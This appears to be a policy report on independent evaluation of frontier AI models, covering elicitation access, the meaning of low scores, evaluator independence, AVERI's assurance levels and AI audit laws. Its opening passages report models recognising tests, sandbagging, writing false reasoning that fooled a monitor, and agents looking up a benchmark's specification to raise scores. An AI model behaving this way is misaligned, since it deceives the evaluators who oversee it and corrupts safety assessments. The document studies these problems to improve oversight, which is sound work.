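A model that sandbags without being told to has to recognise when it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in 2025 that recognition of tests rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent during an experimental OpenAI training run. Researchers who count only what a model writes in its reasoning miss cases in which it recognises a test but doesn't write that down. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites experiments in which models sandbagged and wrote false reasoning that sometimes fooled a monitor. It also mentions probes that detect test awareness in Llama 3.3 70B, but these probes need access to the model's internals.

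A more recent case comes from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. Abdelnabi and colleagues report that agents that had processed about 30 million tokens began to recognise that they were being tested, and searched the web for the benchmark's specification. This probably raised their scores, so recognising a test doesn't necessarily lead to sandbagging. A model that recognises a safety test might also behave better than it would with real users.

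An enclave doesn't prevent any of this. It hides the questions from the developer's staff, but the model still has to read them, and the wording or the tools may reveal that they belong to a test. The evaluator can make recognition harder by taking tasks from real use and giving the model the same system prompt and tools that customers give it. But the evaluator can't be sure this works without knowing what the model responds to, which in Oak's case was two spaces.

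### What the evaluator needs from the developer

Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, and how far an evaluator can take it depends on their access to the model. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, distinguish access to inputs and outputs only (black-box), limited access to internals (grey-box), and full access (white-box). They also describe "de facto white-box" access, which a suitable enclave could provide, where the evaluator can run any process on the model but can't copy its weights.

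| Method | What an enclave could permit | What the developer has to grant |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompts, tools and repeated attempts | Running the evaluator's secret prompts and tools | Control of the system prompt, and a version without safety filters |
| Perplexity on test questions | Calculating it without revealing the questions or the weights | Access to token probabilities for the evaluator's code |
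| Probes and changes to internal values | Reading and altering activity inside the enclave, and releasing only a summary | Enough detail about the architecture to attach the tools, and ideally an honest reference model |
| Fine-tuning | Training a temporary copy on secret demonstrations, testing it and deleting it | Training code that fits the model, extra memory and computing time, and consent to change the weights |

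The enclave makes these methods less risky for the developer, but it doesn't oblige the developer to allow them. In Trask and colleagues' procedure, code runs only after both sides approve it, so the developer can veto fine-tuning. The trial of Pour Demain's audit system suggests that cost need not prevent internal access. If a developer refuses, the evaluator should record the refusal beside the score.

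The signed statement also has to cover the elicitation. It should include the hashes of the original weights, the demonstrations and the training code, and the score after each round of training. Otherwise a developer that runs its own evaluation could train the model on a useless demonstration and report that it had found nothing by fine-tuning.

### What a low score is worth

A success on a fresh task with a sound scorer is strong evidence that the model can do the task. If a hacking exercise requires the model to retrieve a random string of 20 characters, the model can't guess the string, so one retrieval shows that this model with these tools can do the exercise. The model may not succeed reliably, but an attacker can often try again.

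The value of a failure depends on the elicitation. Suppose the evaluator initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the model has a dangerous ability, and *e* is the probability that the evaluator's methods would reveal the ability if it existed. After a failed search, the probability that the model has it anyway is

0.3 × (1 − e) / (0.3 × (1 − e) + 0.7).

This comes to about 18 percent with ordinary prompting (*e* = 0.5) and 2 percent with thorough fine-tuning (*e* = 0.95). Only the second result would justify much confidence that the ability is absent.

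Nobody knows the right value of *e* for a frontier model. Fine-tuning on the matching task recovered the hidden ability in both sandbagging models in the British game, but with only two models tested, the true success rate could be as low as 22 percent at 95 percent confidence. Taylor and colleagues add that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for their own reasons, which might perform well during training and then fail again afterwards.

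An evaluator should therefore report a low score together with the effort behind it, for example "no success on 200 tasks, after fine-tuning on 16 demonstrations and with ten attempts per task". If the tasks are a random sample, this result limits the share of such tasks that the model would solve under the same conditions to about 1.5 percent. It doesn't show that the model can't solve them, because someone with better demonstrations or more computing time may still succeed.

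## Who must verify the result independently

Before a signed report is useful, someone has to rebuild the software and compare the measurements. Someone also has to read the questions and decide whether they support the claim before a score is useful. In Pardasani and Singh's blockchain protocol, a score is "verified" when it matches a hash that the judge published earlier. They expect the protocol to reduce the need for outside researchers who check companies' claims, and they point to January 27, 2025, when Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value after the Chinese company DeepSeek claimed that its R1 model matched OpenAI's o1 and had cost less than $6 million to train. But a matching hash would not have shown an investor whether either of DeepSeek's claims was true.

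### Four verification tasks

People use the phrase "independently verified" for at least four different tasks.

| Task | Question it answers | Who could do it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking signatures and hashes | Does the published evidence match the published result? | Anyone who can rebuild software, such as a university group or a rival | The published evidence and source code |
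| Reproducing the run | Does somebody else get the same result? | For open models, anyone with the hardware. For closed models, a government institute or a contracted evaluator | The questions, and either the weights or a service that runs the committed model |
| Reviewing the test | Does the score support the claim? | Experts in the subject and in measurement | Questions, answers, scoring code and the model's replies, but not the weights |
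| Auditing the organisation | What did the company leave out? | Professional auditors, or a regulator with legal powers | Internal documents, records of computing use, unreleased models and interviews with staff |

DeepSeek's claims about R1 show why repeating a test, reviewing its design and checking the developer's records can't replace one another. R1's weights were public, so anyone with enough GPUs could repeat the mathematics test, AIME 2024, on which DeepSeek reported 79.8 percent for R1 and 79.2 percent for o1. A reviewer would have pointed out that the test has only 30 questions. The difference of 0.6 points is less than a fifth of one question, and the standard error of each score is about 7 points, so the test could not show which model was better. Neither repeating the test nor reviewing it would have verified the cost of training, which only someone with access to DeepSeek's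 records could check.

Anyone can check signatures without permission, and a rival is a good candidate to do so because it gains from finding a mistake. But reproducing a run on a closed model requires the developer's cooperation. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), outside testers often share a single connection to a model and quickly reach its usage limit, so they can't finish large tests before the model is released.

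Companies sometimes ask outsiders to review an evaluation's method, which is separate from verifying its result. When OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss, it fine-tuned the model to estimate the worst that others could do with the weights, and outsiders reviewed the method. Such a review can find a flaw in the design, but the reviewers have to trust the reported results unless they also repeat the training.

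An audit of the organisation can find models and runs that the other three tasks miss. A company may have a well-tested public model and a riskier one that only its staff use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' unedited reasoning. METR was looking for risks from AI agents that the companies use themselves, which testing the public products could not have revealed.

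### Five tests of independence

An evaluator can be a separate organisation and still depend on the developer. Readers can check for this dependence by asking who pays the evaluator, who selects it, who owns the test questions, who controls publication, and who can end the evaluator's access to the model.

An evaluator's fee should not depend on the result, but an evaluator who hopes for another contract may be lenient anyway. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that other industries consider an auditor's independence at risk when one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of the auditor's annual fees. It adds that AI auditors probably could not stay below this limit, because there are so few frontier companies. Evaluators can also depend on companies for things other than money. METR takes no money from AI companies, but its *Featured Research* acknowledges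 that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. METR has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

**Who selects the evaluator.** A developer who can choose between evaluators can improve its chance of a favourable result. Suppose a model is unsafe, and each competent evaluator independently has a 20 percent chance of missing the problem. A developer who secretly commissions five evaluations and publishes only the best one has a 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 67 percent, chance of getting a favourable report. This is the same kind of selective reporting as in the case of the 27 model variants, and a public register of evaluations would expose it in the same way.

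OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written for the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test. In January 2025 it said that OpenAI owned the problems and had access to most of them, along with their solutions. OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on them. There is no evidence that OpenAI broke this promise, but outsiders had no way to check.

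Epoch AI's remedy was to run tests itself and withhold the solutions to about 50 of the 300 problems from OpenAI. If a model did much worse on these, it would suggest that the developer had used the other solutions. But with so few withheld solutions, a model that solves about half of the problems would have to show a gap of roughly 15 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, so a smaller advantage could go unnoticed.

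The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, is a more independent verifier. It owns its tests, keeps some tasks hidden and counts only scores from its own runs on those tasks as verified. That independence let it treat the lower of GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores as the comparable one. But it reaches closed models through the developer's API, which exposes the hidden tasks to the developer, and it can test an unreleased model only if the developer offers it. Its December 2024 result for OpenAI's o3 was genuine, but it came from an early version that customers could not buy. The version OpenAI released the following April was different and scored considerably lower.

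If the developer can block a bad report, readers will see only good ones. Under an agreement with Anthropic, six METR employees now work with the company's hardware, offices and internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can publish without prior approval. Anthropic may redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture.

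Even limited redactions can change what a report appears to show. In the earlier pilot, METR declared that, unless it noted otherwise, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR, but after such a declaration it would have to lie outright, not just stay silent, to hide that a redaction mattered. METR (2026) also published two versions of its review of a section in an Anthropic risk report, with an appendix on the differences. This lets readers see how its assessment changed during its exchange with the company.

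An evaluator that a company can shut out at any time has to consider how its report might affect its access to the next model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, had an agreement with OpenAI for five business days to test Astra before its release, but got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and disclosed that its time was short. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing organisation, said that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

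The table applies the five questions to three arrangements.

| Question | FrontierMath | ARC Prize | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | OpenAI paid for the problems | The foundation, from donations | METR's own funders, though companies provide free use of models |
| Who selects the evaluator? | OpenAI commissioned Epoch AI | Nobody needs to for a public model. The developer decides for an unreleased one | Anthropic |
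| Who owns the questions? | OpenAI | The foundation | METR chooses its own methods |
| Who controls publication? | Epoch AI for its own runs | The foundation | METR, apart from limited redactions |
| Who can end access? | The developer | The developer | Anthropic, since the arrangement is voluntary |

None of the three passes every test. The last test is the hardest for a private organisation to pass, because only a legal duty could stop a developer from withdrawing access to a closed model.

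Anthropic's other embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, has a more obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic pays it, and NPR points out that Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's products to businesses. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) adds that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic's candour is welcome, but it doesn't remove the conflict. A critical report from Accenture would be more convincing than a favourable one, because it would go against the firm's commercial interest.

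### AVERI's assurance levels

Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, founded AVERI, the evaluator in the Gemini pilot. He and his colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much an audit could have found. The levels apply to audits of whole companies rather than single models, and each includes the access of the levels below it.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
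|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | API access to several versions of the model, with safety filters on and off, and a little internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in safety measures | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2 | Several months, $1 million or more | Some access to model internals, samples of training logs, records of computing use, safety documents and staff interviews | Negligence, cherry-picked results, and differences between policy and practice | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
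| AAL-3 | Several years, several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, training data and relevant internal messages, with authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Tampered monitoring equipment, compromised hardware, and collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs across all the company's computers, and inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

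Only AAL-4 is designed to withstand a well-resourced company that cheats whenever it can. At AAL-1, the auditors largely believe what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they gather most of the evidence themselves but assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. AAL-3 would catch most deception, but Brundage and colleagues concede that a very sceptical party would still not rely on it when the stakes are very high.

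AAL-4 would require several teams with no shared dependencies to check the company independently. They would use hardware attestation and open-source software that has been mathematically proved correct. They would also take hardware samples apart to look for tampering, inspect sites without warning and offer rewards to employees who report hidden computing. Brundage and colleagues have in mind agreements between the United States and China, where neither side would accept the other's word.

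The January 2026 proposal recommended AAL-1, which it considered achievable, as the minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. A developer willing to deceive could therefore probably fool any audit that the proposal considered feasible at the time.

The AAL scale measures how much the auditor knows, not how much a reader can check. An auditor with full access could still publish conclusions without evidence. An AAL-1 evaluator, however, could publish commitments and a log of its runs with little effort, and outsiders could then catch some of the auditor's errors as well as the company's. A good audit report should therefore state its assurance level and list which findings others can verify.

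### Cost, security, scarce auditors and false assurance

The cost estimates are very uncertain, by the paper's own account. Fortune (2026) reports that AVERI wanted $13 million for 14 staff and two years of operations, or $6.5 million a year. The "several million dollars" a year for AAL-4 would therefore pay for about one organisation of AVERI's size, which seems too little for several independent teams, surprise inspections and destructive tests of hardware. The costs are still small for the companies concerned. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity. Anthropic's $200 million a year would pay for 20 audits a year at $10 million each. Cost is a better objection to imposing the higher levels on small developers.

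Security is a more serious concern, because every auditor with access to weights or internal documents is another person whom a spy could bribe or hack. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell preferred evaluations at the company's own site but considered them then unfeasible. METR's team at Anthropic shows that at least one company has since found a way. Brundage and colleagues suggest adding protection with company-controlled laptops, rooms that documents can't leave, and a division of work in which no auditor sees everything. But an on-site evaluator who uses the developer's computers can hardly hide the questions from the developer. Enclaves can help when the evaluator's questions are secret too.

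Auditors are also scarce. NPR quotes an estimate of a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, and people with the right skills have often worked for an AI company or have friends at one. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but would allow recent employees of AI companies to do narrow technical jobs under someone else's direction. Brundage told Fortune that accounting and testing firms could also enter the field. They know how to audit an organisation, but would need specialists to check a test for sandbagging or a broken scorer.

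Some critics distrust even evaluators that are independent of the AI companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company, whose staff helped write AVERI's proposal, and donors who want more auditing. Several other contributors to the proposal work for organisations that carry out evaluations and would gain business if audits were required. These ties are a reason for evaluators to disclose their funders and beliefs as well as their clients, but not a reason to reject the proposal. Publishing evidence also helps, because a recomputed score doesn't depend on anyone's opinions.

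False assurance is the strongest of the four objections. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said of METR's team, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and to miss whatever it has no time to read, though he would still rather have the arrangement than not.

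Six people are more likely to miss a rare problem than a common one. If they read a tenth of the relevant documents, chosen at random, they have a 96 percent chance of coming across a problem that appears in 30 of the full set, but only a 27 percent chance if it appears in three. Neither figure would apply if Anthropic chose the documents. In an honest report, the team would therefore state what it examined, who selected it and what it left out, so that nobody mistakes a partial review for proof that there are no problems.

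Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. They suggest that a separate body inspect the auditors and be able to withdraw their accreditation, like the board that has overseen auditors of American public companies since the Enron accounting scandal.

### What laws and pledges require

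Few current rules require developers to let outsiders test their models, and none in the table requires them to publish evidence that others can verify.

| Measure | From when | What it requires | Verifiable evidence or an opinion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Underlying duties apply from August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 | Companies that sign must have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, with exceptions | An evaluator's findings, mainly for the regulator |
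| California's AB 1405 | January 1, 2029 | Auditors must register, avoid conflicts of interest and sign their reports | An opinion, with a signed statement that the auditor followed the law |
| California's SB 813 | Signed September 9, 2026 | The state must set up a way to approve independent verification organisations | An approved organisation's assessment |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Six companies promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator | An opinion, and the promise is voluntary |
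| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Accenture from September 2026, METR from October 2026 | Access similar to an employee's, and for METR the right to publish | An opinion based on inside access |

Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code requires external evaluation with two exceptions, which is stricter than the recommendation that NPR describes. A signatory may skip the evaluation if its model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives companies little reason to help the field grow. The code doesn't require attestation or public commitments.

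California's two laws regulate auditors but do not require third-party evaluation of AI models. NPR reported later that month that no law did. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows how the registration law became weaker as it moved through the legislature. An early version would have started in 2027 and barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after an audit. According to its summary, the final version starts in 2029 and bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the client only while the audit is under way. It also contains a general ban on conflicts of interest, whose effect will depend on how strictly the state applies it.

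The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 because there are no agreed standards for judging an auditor's work. Its representative warned that a registry without standards would "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. Supporters replied that businesses already depend on audited accounts and called the bill a good first step. Both sides have a point, because a registry makes it easier to find out who signed a misleading report, but the signature does not show which model ran or whether the test was sound.

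SB 813 could supply some of the missing standards. According to CIO Dive, it governs how outside organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law. An earlier version also covered assessments under an "advanced safety standard", according to a California State Assembly analysis. If the final rules keep this idea, the state could use the standard to require verifiable evidence, for example by having auditors register each run in advance and commit to the model they tested.

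The White House accord lets the companies that signed it, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, choose their auditors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has expressed interest in embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it shows sensitive material to evaluators, who then share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public. The evaluators largely decide how much evidence to share. The redactions that CNA lists do not obviously cover a salted hash of the weights, a list of registered runs or a count of failed tests, so METR could publish all three with its opinion.
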